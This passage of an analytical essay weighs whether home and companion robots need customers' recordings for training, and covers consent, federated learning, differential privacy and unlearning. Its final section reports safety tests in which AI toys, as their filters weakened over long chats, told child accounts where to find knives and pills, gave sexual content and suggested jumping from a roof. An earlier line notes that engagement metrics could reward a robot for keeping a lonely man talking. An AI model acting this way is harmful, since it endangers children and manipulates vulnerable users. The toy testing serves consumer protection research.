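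The magazine's reporter found the cleaning uneven. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. Tau's co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. A second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Weinzierl said the robot can now vacuum and mop without human help. Making beds and folding laundry still require a person to perform the motions while sensors pass them to the robot. Koch hopes to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029.

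### NEO: permission from the owner, and a price for refusing

NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). It more closely resembles Moxie and ElliQ, because 1X sells it partly as a companion. 1X's product page, *NEO*, advertises jokes, stories, conversation through a built-in language model and a memory that personalises them. The robot has four microphones.

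When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO in 2025, a person controlled it during every task. NEO probably could not do a job longer than 30 seconds on its own, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. 1X addresses this with Expert Mode, in which the owner books a session for a chore NEO does not know and an employee guides the robot through it remotely, "helping NEO learn while getting the job done". Unlike Tau's operators, the employee can hear the household as well as see it.

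Owners have more control than Tau's customers do. They decide in an app when an operator may take over, and 1X blocks any takeover they have not approved. They can set no-go zones and have people blurred in the operator's view, though 1X may or may not blur them in the recordings it trains on. Børnich acknowledged that a security breach is always possible.

1X clearly wants Expert sessions for training, since Børnich said that customers would have to let operators look into their homes so that the company could collect training data. It is less clear whether 1X also trains on the chores NEO does alone or the conversations it has while doing them. 1X writes that NEO "learns and unlocks new capabilities" with continued use, which could mean that it remembers one household's habits or that the whole fleet learns from each robot. 1X's privacy policy, dated 27 October 2025, covers visitors to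 the company's website and doesn't mention what the robot records.

An owner can refuse by never booking an Expert session, and BGR mentions that owners can opt out of some collection and sharing of data from the live video. But Expert sessions are for the chores NEO can't yet do on its own, so an owner who refuses them has paid $20,000 for a robot that opens doors, fetches things and tells jokes, at least until the shared model improves.

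It would improve anyway, because other owners would have agreed. One household's refusal would barely affect the fleet, but if every household refused, 1X would lose that source of data. Børnich's argument therefore shows that the company needs some homes, but not that it needs any particular one or that TechRadar's "every user and home" is right. How far a company could get with volunteers depends on how quickly performance rises with data.

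### What more data buys

The most direct measurements come from Generalist AI, a Californian company that builds models for many kinds of robot. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, reports a scaling law, a curve that predicts how much a model improves as its training grows. The company pretrained models on different amounts of data, tuned them for a set of tasks, and measured how far each model's predicted movements were from the correct ones. The error fell predictably as the pretraining data grew. A company can use such a curve to estimate how much more data it needs to reach a given level of performance on a task such as handling clothes. The full dataset contained 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. Generalist AI later reported that every task it tracked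 improved at once, even though the model had no special training for any of them.

Generalist's next model, GEN-1, followed five months later. It raised average success to 99% on tasks where earlier models reached 64%, and worked about three times faster, The Robot Report wrote in April 2026. Each of these results took only an hour of data from the robot itself. By then the company had collected over half a million hours of pretraining data.

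The scaling law shows that prediction error falls as the amount of data grows, but it doesn't show how much a thousand extra homes would add compared with a thousand extra hours in a warehouse. A robot that succeeds 99 times in 100 at a task its developers chose may still fail in a stranger's utility room.

Physical Intelligence, another Californian robotics company, has better evidence on how robots perform in unfamiliar rooms. Rivière and Denain single out its models for folding laundry and tidying in homes they had not seen, with objects new to them. They found that nobody had really tested this for most other household tasks. Even with laundry and tidying, harder problems remain, such as an unfamiliar control panel or food that has dried onto a plate. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on a separate set of difficult tasks, which included turning a key. Most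 of these tasks had less than nine hours of specific training data. Rivière and Denain think that a robot which cleaned and folded laundry with more than 90% reliability could find a large market at around $20,000, so reliability still needs to improve.

Home robots do not yet supply much of the data that might close the gap. Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by November 2026. If each took an hour and used two robots, they produced about 400 hours of data, less than a thousandth of Generalist's collection. Koch's target is 1,000 cleanings a week by 2027. On the same assumptions, Tau would then record about 104,000 hours a year and need roughly five years to match what Generalist already has.

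A large fleet of NEOs could get there faster. If 10,000 owners each booked one hour with an expert every week, 1X would gather 520,000 hours in a year. It would also need 250 operators working 40 hours a week with no gaps between sessions. The Gadgeteer's point that Tau's teleoperated service "scales with people, not just code" applies here too. The argument from data is much stronger for a large fleet of home robots than for today's small fleets.

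More data also might not be enough. Goldberg told CBS News that home robots need another decade of science before they can clean effectively. But according to The Gadgeteer, a company called Gatsby said its humanoid robot completed a fully autonomous cleaning in San Francisco in May 2026, at $150 a visit. One cleaning proves little about reliability, but it suggests that Goldberg's estimate may be too long.

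### Other ways to get the data

Generalist's success counts against the argument that robots must learn in customers' homes, because it did not depend on customers' robots. The company relied on "data hands", wearable pincers that capture small movements and video as a person does manual work. A company can recruit adults for this, pay them and explain what the recordings are for. The wearer can also choose when to put the pincers on, while a visitor to a robot owner's home has no similar control over when the robot records. Generalist's earlier GEN-0 announcement included the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data".

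That heading overstates things for homes, for the reasons Rivière and Denain give. People wearing pincers also don't make a robot's mistakes, so somebody still has to record failures and recoveries on a real robot. But an hour of robot data per task is very little, and a company could record it in its own test kitchen. Another reason for insisting on data from one's own fleet is that movements recorded with one body might be useless to another. That reason is weaker now that Generalist AI has adapted GEN-1 to many different robot hands.

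Simulation is a second alternative. A simulated kitchen exposes nobody's private belongings, and developers can change its layout thousands of times overnight. SkildAI pretrains its models on huge numbers of simulated robots with different bodies, and 1X also generates simulated training data. But a simulator may not include situations its builders did not think of, such as a rack that sticks because someone has jammed a chopstick behind it. TechRadar's writer accepts that simulation has helped self-driving cars and humanoids but doubts that it can prepare a robot for the unexpected.

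The most interesting challenge comes from 1X itself, which announced a "world model" in January 2026, less than three months after Børnich's interview. A world model is an AI system that predicts what will happen next in a scene. NEO's world model learned mostly from internet-scale video and was then tuned on robot data. When someone gives NEO a request, the model generates a short video of NEO carrying it out, and a second model converts the video into movements. 1X (2026) said that this let NEO attempt tasks with no examples in its dataset, including ironing a shirt and operating a toilet seat. The company describes the speed at which operators can collect data as a long-standing bottleneck, and presents the world model as a way around it.

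Even with its world model, 1X probably still needs its customers' data, but less of it may have to come from experts guiding the robot. The company says that NEO can now collect its own data and teach itself new skills. If NEO does so in customers' homes, fewer strangers will look through its cameras, but the cameras will still be recording. The announcement gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often NEO finishes the tasks it attempts.

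The companies disagree about which data source will work best. Generalist trained GEN-1 from scratch and argues for going beyond world models. Rivière and Denain list Physical Intelligence, SkildAI, 1X and Generalist as following four different approaches to pretraining. Until one approach clearly outperforms the others, it is hard to accept that recording customers is the only way. But it may well be the cheapest way to collect valuable data on the failures that happen in ordinary homes.

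### From chores to conversation

This argument concerns robots that handle objects, but many home robots mainly talk. *Beyond Tasks* (Menik and Jayalath, 2026) extends it to companions, proposing robotic pets that learn continually from the people they live with. It describes a "data flywheel" in which use produces data, data improves the robot and a better robot gets more use. A pet has an advantage over a cleaning robot because it has something to do all day. Owners would also teach it by praising it, correcting it or repeating themselves. The paper reports no experiment, and Menik and Jayalath add that a robot that is always on may observe more sensitive information. They suggest collecting less data and processing more of it on the robot.

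Several parts of the case for chores do not carry over to conversation. When a rack sticks, an operator can show the robot the right movement, and anyone can see whether it worked. Conversation rarely has one right answer for an operator to demonstrate. If a lonely man tells his robot that he misses his wife and an operator takes over, a stranger would be speaking to him in the robot's voice. The company could have a computer judge the replies instead, but it would need a way to measure how good they are. The easiest measure, how long he keeps talking, could reward the robot for discouraging him from ending the conversation.

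A cleaning robot does not need recordings of speech to learn to clean. Tau trains its models with the microphones off. A company that wants to keep conversations for training has to justify that separately, because the difficulty of tasks like unloading a dishwasher does not justify it.

Most importantly, robots have too few records of physical work to learn from, while language models have had trillions of words. A rough estimate suggests that a fleet of talking robots would add little to that text.

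| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in use | 10,000 | Assumption |
| Speech each robot records | 20 minutes a day | Assumption |
| Speaking rate | 130 words a minute | Assumption |
| Tokens per English word | 1.33 | Assumption |
| Words recorded in a year | 9.5 billion | 10,000 × 20 × 130 × 365 |
| Tokens recorded in a year | 12.6 billion | Words × 1.33 |

Large language models train on trillions of words. The fleet's 9.5 billion words, or twelve billion tokens, are less than 1% of one trillion. The fleet would have to listen for over a century to record a trillion words.

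The estimate is probably too high as well. If we also assume 200 words per conversation, the 13 million conversations in the exposed Eiliko database would total only 2.6 billion words, from nearly seven times as many robots as in the table. Filtering would reduce the total further, as it did for the researchers who kept only a quarter of their chatbot conversations.

Companion robots therefore record so few words that they hardly matter to a developer of general models. Their data could be especially valuable only for the kind of speech it contains, such as children's conversation. If all 10,000 robots belonged to children, they would record 26 million words a day. In a little over a day, they would pass the 29 million English words in CHILDES, a child-speech archive that researchers have been building for decades. It might take two or three days, because young children speak more slowly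 than the 130 words a minute assumed here. Talk with a robot also differs from talk with a parent. Even so, a toy maker could quickly own a far larger collection of children's conversation than any that researchers share.

The same could be true of other scarce speech, such as older people describing their symptoms or one person confiding in the same listener over several years. The most valuable recordings for training are therefore often the ones people least want a company to keep.

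But because conversational data is scarce, even a modest amount would be a big improvement, and collecting it would not require a whole fleet. At the table's rates, 400 families would produce about 31 million words in a month, slightly more than CHILDES holds. A company could recruit 400 families, tell them exactly what it wanted, pay them and let them listen to the recordings before handing them over. There is at least a serious argument that robots must learn to handle dishwashers from thousands of real homes, but a company that trains on every customer's conversations by default would have to explain why a few hundred volunteers would not be enough.

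## The case for collecting only with consent and as little as possible

Most privacy scholars and robot-design researchers would accept collecting data from the 400 paid volunteers but object to the default. In their view, a company may collect data in a home if people agree to each purpose and little data leaves the robot. Lawyers call the second condition data minimisation, which means a company collects and keeps no more data than it needs for a stated purpose.

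Two theories of privacy support this view. *Designing Commercial Therapeutic Robots for Privacy Preserving Systems and Ethical Research Practices* (Sedenberg, Chuang and Mulligan, 2016) applies both to robots that provide therapy at home. The Fair Information Practices, which date from 1973, treat privacy as control, so people can see and correct records about themselves and refuse new uses. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits the setting where someone shared it. The theories usually agree, but they can lead to different conclusions once somebody has clicked "I agree".

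### A confidence told to a robot

Nissenbaum developed the theory of contextual integrity in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), partly because older accounts of privacy dealt badly with surveillance in public places, where little is secret. Her standard example, in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), is that patients accept a doctor sharing their details with a specialist but would be shocked to learn that the doctor had sold them to a marketing company. The information leaves the doctor's office in both cases, but only the sale breaks the norms of health care.

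Nissenbaum compares two flows of information by five things: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the terms on which it passes (the "transmission principle"). The two flows could be, for example, the child telling Moxie about crying at school because Ben is moving away, and a company later using the transcript to train a general model.

| | The child tells Moxie | A company trains a general model |
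|---|---|---|
| Subject | The child and Ben | The child and Ben |
| Sender | The child | The robot's maker |
| Recipient | Moxie, and perhaps a parent | The model's developer, and possibly its users |
| Type of information | A confidence about a friend | A sample of a child's speech |
| Terms | In confidence, in return for comfort | As a condition of using the robot |

Almost everything has changed except the people concerned, but deciding whether the change is wrong requires knowing the norms for talking to a robot, and robots are too new to have settled ones. For such cases, Nissenbaum advises looking for a familiar activity with the same purpose. She adds that a company should be judged by how it presents its service, so a website that calls itself a university should meet a university's standards. Embodied presented Moxie as a support for children's emotional development, so the closest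 comparison is a school counsellor or a diary, both of which are confidential. People interviewed about robots in elder care held a similar view, and *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) concludes that a robot should not pass on what residents tell it.

Confidentiality also helps the robot do its job. Nissenbaum quotes US Treasury Secretary Andrew Mellon, who in 1925 compared filing a tax return to confiding in a lawyer and said that taxpayers are honest because the information goes no further than the government. A child who expects strangers to use a secret will probably not tell the robot, which then can't help.

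On this reasoning, using the transcript to correct Moxie's misunderstandings of children is much easier to defend than using it to train a general model, because the child wanted better comfort. Selling the company would be a problem even if the parents had accepted a clause allowing it. Sedenberg and colleagues imagine a seven-year-old who uses a learning robot for three years. A larger company buys the maker, and when the child is 30 it uses the old records to advertise developmental products for his new baby. Nissenbaum argues that databases of personal information should not change hands like buildings and furniture.

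One weakness of the theory, which Nissenbaum concedes in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), is that raw signals such as mouse clicks and motion-detector readings escape privacy norms because they have no meaning on their own. Robots produce many such signals, including touches, positions and times of day, and software can combine them to guess at a person's health.

People may also have few norms about the company behind the machine. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of AI assistants with memory, participants had detailed views on what the assistant should do with their disclosures but much vaguer views about the platform. Some privacy designs also leave out the company. *CONFIDANT* (2022) presents software that limits how fully a social robot answers questions about private matters. A robot using it could keep a child's secret from their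 brother while the company that made the robot stored the transcript.

The best experimental evidence fits neither theory well. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 scenarios each in which someone shared their conversations, and asked them to rate how appropriate this was from 0 to 100. Ratings fell by about four points when nobody had told the user about the collection, by two when personal details were left in the data, and by just over one when the data was not anonymised. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a big technology company, or whether the purpose was training future AI models or improving the user's experience. Under contextual integrity, one would expect both recipient and purpose to matter.

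But even with consent, anonymisation and the removal of personal details, the estimated rating was only 41, below the neutral point of 50. Simply informing people worked about as well as asking for their consent. Tran and colleagues suggest that people may object to sharing data whatever the conditions. The participants were adults judging invented scenarios about a chatbot, and parents might well draw finer distinctions about a child's robot.

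### Asking about training separately

Nissenbaum doubts that companies can rely on consent as much as they do. A notice that covers every use of the data is too long to read, while a short one omits details that matter, such as who the company's business partners are. She calls this the transparency paradox. Patients also sign consent forms they only half understand, but medical training, licensing and professional codes help protect them, and a robot's owner has few such safeguards.

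Sedenberg and colleagues therefore borrow from medical research, where participants must be informed, understand the information and agree voluntarily. The Belmont Report, which set out these principles for American researchers, suggests testing whether people have understood. Embodied's single consent for Moxie met the voluntary requirement least well, because the robot stopped working if a parent withdrew consent.

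A separate opt-in for training would fix this. During set-up, the owner would agree only to the processing the robot needs to answer. A few weeks later, when the owner knows what the household says to the robot, the app would ask whether the company may use the conversations to improve the robot and, separately, whether it may use them to train general models. Both settings would default to "no", and the robot would work the same whatever the owner chose. The app could also show the owner the transcripts before they decide.

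Default settings matter a lot. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains on ChatGPT users' content by default and that people struggle to find or use the setting that stops it. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), which is about AI companions' memory, distinguishes keeping information from having permission to use it for a particular purpose. For example, a robot might be right to remember that its owner's wife has died but still not have permission to mention it at breakfast. Training a model on that information is another use and needs its own permission.

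*Towards Designing Privacy-Compliant Social Robots for Use in Private Households* (Horstmann, Diekmann and colleagues, 2020) presents 14 mock-up screens of a companion app for a household robot. An owner could look through the robot's cameras, see where it is, lock it out of rooms, mute its microphone, and read or delete what it has learned. A "curiosity" setting, low by default, would control how much the robot tries to find out about its owner. By default, the robot would also not start conversations with visitors.

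Ten students in Bielefeld, Germany, looked at printouts of the app's screens and rated statements from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree). They found their data clearly displayed (1.7) and felt in control of it (1.1), but were less convinced that the processing was transparent (0.6). They disliked the idea of the robot storing passwords or religious beliefs (−1.5). Nobody used a working app with a real robot, so the test shows that the students liked the controls, but not whether they would use them.

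Consent is the weak point. The app asks for it once, through an "I Agree" button on the terms of use, with no separate choice about training. Horstmann and colleagues treat that click as covering even a phone call in which the owner discusses health problems with a doctor. The owner can mute the robot first, but has to remember to. Horstmann and colleagues are more careful about visitors, and point out that telling owners to switch the robot off would wrongly shift the company's legal duty onto the owners.

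### Signals that people can check

Some of the people Bell and colleagues interviewed wanted to see or hear when a robot was recording. Moxie had a blue light for this. But such lights depend on software or wiring, and *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (2026) describes how reports of attackers disabling laptops' webcam lights have made people distrust the lights. Many prefer to cover the lens because anyone can see that a cover works and nobody can remove it over the internet, though they also forget to put it back.

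*Ask Before It Tells* (2026) describes a bedside robot that turns its head to the wall and retracts its lens behind an "eyelid" when someone shows it a palm. The trials did not use this state, and whether people understand it is not yet known. It also ends after a set time, so a patient who wants longer privacy would have to keep track of when it ends.

In Brookings' *When robots are everywhere, what happens to the data they collect?*, the security researcher Brittany Postnikoff proposes signs where robots operate, and a button on the robot that people can press to learn about its sensors and opt out of data it already holds. Postnikoff treats the button as a last resort, because someone close enough to press it may already have given the robot a lot of information.

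These signals would alert a visitor that a robot is recording but not inform them about training, which may happen months later on a server.

### Keeping data on the robot

On-device processing means analysing data on the robot without sending it to the company's servers. Robot vacuums have made the most progress with it. In February 2026, a security flaw came to light in the Romo vacuums made by DJI, the Chinese drone company. The flaw exposed live camera feeds, microphone audio and home maps from thousands of devices before DJI patched it, according to *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, 2026). By then Romo had already earned several security certificates and ratings, which DJI lists with 2025 dates in *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*.

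That autumn DJI introduced Local Data Mode for its newer Romo 2. The setting cuts the DJI app's internet connection so that photos and videos cannot reach outside servers, according to Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy*. Wilmot (2026) reports in *DJI adds new privacy setting to its robot vacuums* that navigation and obstacle avoidance still work, so the vacuum can clean floors without the cloud. Other Romo models don't yet have the mode, but DJI lets Romo owners delete footage automatically every 14 days.

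A companion robot is harder to keep offline, because it has to recognise speech, compose a reply and speak it, and the models that do this best are too large for a cheap toy. The robot can still do some of this work itself, as Moxie did when it analysed children's faces, but Embodied kept the results. An owner who is told that data is "processed on the device" therefore also needs to know what the robot sends out afterwards.

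One compromise is for the robot to remove personal details before it sends the text. Rescriber, a research tool for chatbots, spots personal information in a message and offers to delete it or make it vaguer before the user sends it. A robot could similarly change "Ben is moving away" to "a friend is moving away". But a child who is speaking can't check the change first, as someone typing can, so the robot would have to decide alone what to remove, and it would sometimes miss personal details.

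### Sharing updates in place of recordings

Federated learning lets many devices train one model while each keeps its own recordings. The company sends the current model to, say, 1,000 robots. Each robot trains its copy on the conversations it holds and sends back only an update, which lists the changes to the model's internal numbers. The company averages the updates, giving more weight to robots with more data, applies the average to the shared model and starts another round. Google began testing the method on its Gboard phone keyboard in 2017.

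A robot's update can reveal the data it was trained on. If a robot's only new conversation is about Ben, its update pushes the model towards predicting the words of that conversation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed in 2019 that they could reconstruct training images and text from the kind of numbers that devices share. A cryptographic method called secure aggregation reduces this risk by letting the company see only the sum of many robots' updates.

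The method suits a humanoid that can train overnight on its charger better than a plush toy, which may have too little computing power. Engineers also can't see what went wrong, which matters more when a robot struggles with a stuck dishwasher rack than when a child has already corrected it by saying "no, I meant the other story".

In terms of contextual integrity, federated learning changes much less than it seems to. The recording stays at home, but what the child told the robot in confidence still helps train a model for strangers, and the company still benefits. A family would need to agree to this just as it would to uploading the recording.

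### What a trained model can give away

A model can store parts of the recordings it was trained on, even if those recordings never leave the home. In 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The passages included names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared in only one training document. In 2023, researchers recovered more than 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) cite both results in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* as evidence that general models can leak personal information.

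Models are also more likely to memorise text that appears more often in the training data. An old man who tells his robot the same story every evening is therefore at greater risk than someone who tells it once.

Differential privacy is the main mathematical defence. It limits how much any one record can affect a result. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

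Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less the output depends on whether the record was included. At ε = 0 the output would not depend on the data at all and would be useless.

Suppose a company with 10,000 robots wants to know how many households talked about illness today. Each robot reports the truth with a probability of 52.5% and the opposite otherwise. A "yes" is then 0.525 ÷ 0.475, or about 1.105, times as likely from a household that talked about illness as from one that did not. This gives each report ε = 0.1, because e^0.1 is also about 1.105. One report reveals almost nothing about the household that sent it. The noise partly cancels out over all the robots, but the estimate will still typically be off by about ten percentage points. Reducing the typical error to one point would take a million robots.

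The protection covers one report. When the same household sends more, the values of ε add up.

| Utterances from one household | Total ε | Largest factor (e^ε) | How sure an observer starting at 50% could become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.105 | 52.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 100 | 10 | about 22,000 | 99.995% |

A company could truthfully advertise ε = 0.1 for each utterance while its guarantee for a household that contributed 100 utterances was ε = 10. A family that talks to its robot for 20 minutes a day would probably pass 100 utterances on the first day.

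The factor of 22,000 in the last row is a worst case. In the illness example, an observer would reach it only if all 100 noisy reports agreed, which would almost never happen. If the true answer were the same every time, taking the majority of the reports would give the right answer about 69% of the time. A more careful calculation, which allows the guarantee to fail once in 100,000 times, lowers the total to about ε = 5.9, a factor of roughly 350, which is still far worse than 1.105.

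The remedy is to protect the household as a unit. During training, the company limits how much one household's combined conversations can change the model, then adds enough noise to hide a change of that size. This makes the model less accurate unless very many households take part. Google chose a smaller unit for VaultGemma, a small general model released in September 2025. It guaranteed an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and warned that the model could still learn facts that recur in many sequences. It also said the model was about as useful as models trained without this kind of protection five years earlier. A year of conversation at 20 minutes a day would fill about 1,200 such sequences, so a robot maker that copied this guarantee would protect a household's conversation only one short stretch at a time.

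Even a household guarantee does not protect Ben. If five of his classmates have robots and all mention that he is moving, the data from five households will include that fact.

### Changing one's mind after training

A family might let a company train on its conversations and regret it a year later. The company can delete the transcripts, but a language model trained on them does not store them as separate records that can be found and removed. In *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children*, Addae, Rogachova and colleagues (2026) explain that the information may be spread across the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), caches and other by-products.

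Retraining a model without a family's data is the only sure way to remove the data's influence, and whether that is realistic depends on the model. A company could retrain a small add-on, like the one Kim and colleagues trained in about two days, every month without the data of families that had withdrawn, but no company will retrain a large general model from scratch because one household withdrew.

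Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result at lower cost by adjusting a finished model until it behaves as if it had never seen the data. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues judged that the methods had limited reliability because they often left some of the information behind or damaged the model. Research published in 2025 showed that supposedly removed knowledge can also be recovered. In one study, models retained about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, but the figure rose to 83% after the team compressed the models to 4-bit numbers. Developers routinely use this kind of compression to run models on cheap hardware, including robots. Other researchers recovered such knowledge with a little extra training on related text.

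In 2026, Addae and colleagues still list unlearning among the available safeguards. But Tau Robotics tells its cleaning customers that it cannot "un-train" a model, even though it would benefit from reassuring them.

Minimising data can also conflict with consent, because a company can honour a withdrawal only if it knows which recordings came from which family. Longpre and colleagues found that AI developers commonly combine datasets without tracking where the material came from. Embodied created the same problem when it made Moxie's transcripts hard to trace to protect children's identities. An honest opt-in would therefore warn people that training is hard to reverse. The company could also wait a few months before training on the recordings, so that families have time to reconsider while their recordings can still be kept out of training.

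US regulators have sometimes made companies delete the models they built from users' data. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had misled users about the feature and kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. A settlement finalized in 2021 required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos and videos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about Kurbo, a weight-loss app that the government said had collected children's data without their parents' permission. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

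The case closest to home robots is the FTC's 2023 action against Ring, Amazon's home-camera company. The FTC alleged that Ring had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and had used videos to train algorithms without consent. The settlement required Ring to delete models derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

These orders punish companies for obtaining or using data wrongly, so they don't help a family that freely agreed and then reconsidered. They also concerned companies' own specialised models. If a general model was trained on some toy's transcripts, a regulator might hesitate to order its deletion because millions of people use it. Deletion is a more realistic threat for a robot maker, and a good practical reason to keep proof of each family's consent.

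### What strict limits cost

Robot makers reply that strict limits weaken personalisation, which is much of what they sell. A companion that forgets everything overnight can't ask how a hospital appointment went. Tran and colleagues' survey gives this some support, because people seem comfortable with a machine remembering what they told it. Participants were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history for more personal answers (63 out of 100), but not their search history (35), the contents of their device (21) or their email (17).

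However, a robot does not need to train a shared model to remember one family. Stored notes like Moxie's are enough, and the robot can keep them in its own storage or in an encrypted account. A company that says it needs the data for personalisation has therefore justified collecting only the notes.

The makers have a stronger point about quality, because a model small enough for a toy will usually talk less well than one in a data centre. Addae and colleagues list seven principles of "privacy by design", the practice of building privacy in from the start, including that privacy is compatible with a system's other goals. That was true of DJI's vacuum but is less true of conversation. A company can reduce the loss in quality by sending speech to the cloud for an answer and deleting it straight afterwards, though the speech still leaves the home.

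Differential privacy also reduces accuracy unevenly. The noise it adds hides whatever is unusual about one person, and researchers found in 2019 that accuracy drops most for groups with little data. A robot that already has trouble understanding a stammer or a rare accent might get worse at it.

Sedenberg and colleagues want companies to build informed consent into therapeutic robots from the beginning so that researchers can use the data, and they call a failure to do so a tremendous loss. To help a robot understand a child with a stammer, its maker could recruit paid volunteers, as it could for other scarce kinds of speech. Recruiting them is slower and more expensive than adding a line to the terms of use. But the families whose speech the robot understands worst have the most to gain from agreeing, so they may be easier to recruit than makers expect.

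## The case for keeping AI companions out of children's toys

A separate opt-in for training only helps if someone in the family can give meaningful consent. Several American children's groups doubt that anyone can when the robot is a toy. A six-year-old does not know what a server is, and parents seldom know what data the toy sends. These groups want makers to prove that an AI toy is safe before any child plays with it.

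Advocacy groups differ on how far to go. Fairplay wants shops to stop selling AI toys, and Children Now, a Californian group, sponsored the four-year ban that California passed in 2026. In January, Common Sense Media (2026) advised parents to buy no AI toy for a child of 5 or under and to be extremely cautious at ages 6 to 12. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that tests toys every year, has moved towards the stricter position. In 2025 it mainly wanted regulators to enforce the consumer and privacy laws that already apply to AI products, as The National (2025) reported. By June 2026 its Californian counterpart, CALPIRG, supported the ban.

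In November 2026, Fairplay and more than 150 other groups and experts wrote to the heads of Amazon and eBay about AI toys. They invoked the precautionary principle, which requires the seller of a risky product to prove it harmless. According to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), they wanted the toys "shown to be safe before they reach children".

### Whether a child or a parent can agree

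Young children do not fully understand that AI toys record and analyse them, according to Fairplay's November 2025 advisory *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids*. Fairplay cites a 2017 study in which researchers interviewed parents and children and watched them use two internet-connected toys, a talking dinosaur and Mattel's Hello Barbie. The children were often unaware that other people might hear what they told the toy. Hello Barbie was much simpler than today's toys. It sent the child's words to a server and picked the best match from thousands of prewritten lines, though it could bring up a detail the child had mentioned weeks earlier.

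*Toys that listen, talk, and play*, the 2026 study with the scenario about a toy repeating a child's secret, reports on two design sessions in which eight children aged 6 to 11 played with, experimented with and talked about three AI toys. The children were curious and treated the toys as social beings, but their play turned adversarial when the toys kept misunderstanding them. The sample is too small to settle much, and the study focused more on relationships than on recordings. Still, a child who is working out what a toy is like is probably not thinking about the company behind it. Even the adults who discussed AI assistants with memory had only vague views about the company.

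To agree to training, a child would have to understand much more than that. The child who told Moxie about Ben would need to know that the sentence could help train a product for strangers, and that deleting it later might not undo the training. "It's ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm here," Rachel Franz of Fairplay said in a statement (Michigan Public, 2025).

Parents are usually expected to decide whether a toy may collect their child's data. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) accepts that they can consent for their children, but doubts that many know enough to do it well. It found that toy makers write privacy policies for lawyers, and that some toys' transcripts, which are supposed to let parents check on conversations, left out words without explanation. In the group's national poll, 42% of parents wanted an AI toy to save no data at all. Another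 27% would accept storage if they could view and delete the data, and 19% only if it stayed on the device. Parents were therefore split almost evenly over storage, and using the data to train AI goes further than storing it.

Parents agree to things their children can't understand, such as surgery, but surgery is meant to help the child, while training a model mostly helps the company. American rules for medical research reflect this difference. If a study offers a child no direct benefit, a parent may normally enrol the child only when the risk is at most slightly above minimal, and researchers must also ask any child old enough to answer. By that standard, a parent could probably allow training on a conversation about dinosaurs, but training on three years of a child's confidences would be much harder to justify.

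A parent's refusal also has to work. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that in PIRG's 2026 tests, one toy unexpectedly took photographs even though the researchers had switched on the setting meant to prevent it. Even a parent who fully understood that toy would have had no effective way to refuse.

### What the toy tests found

PIRG first included AI toys in its annual report in 2025. Its researchers tested four toys sold for children aged 3 to 12. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists them as Curio's stuffed rocket Grok, FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, the Miko 3, and a small plastic robot called Robot MINI. The researchers asked the toys about dangerous objects and adult subjects, and kept the conversations going because chatbots' safeguards tend to weaken over time.

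Kumma, a toy bear, did worst. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, although OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its models. The bear told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and described how to light a match. In a conversation about sex, it introduced explicit ideas that the researchers had not mentioned. *SB 867* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state's bill, reproduces several of these exchanges.

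A year later PIRG tested seven toys, and two of them failed in much the same way. The $120 GoLabs AI Panda gave the researchers "a detailed 10-point list" of places to find knives at home, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The Alilo Smart AI Bunny also gave sexually explicit answers, and both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on. The Miko 3 had improved. It protested less when the researchers ended a conversation, and they could turn its chatbot off completely.

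Common Sense Media reviewed three toys, Curio's Grem, Bondu and the Miko 3. Its researchers set up accounts for children aged 6 to 13, asked the toys specific questions and also played with them freely. They rated 27% of the toys' outputs as unsuitable for children. When a tester using an eight-year-old's account said they liked jumping from a bunk bed and asked where else they could jump from, the Miko 3 suggested a tree, a bench, a roof or a window. Bondu responded well to a series of statements about self-harm and alerted the parent's account, but in a later exchange it gave information about dangerous household chemicals and sent no alert.

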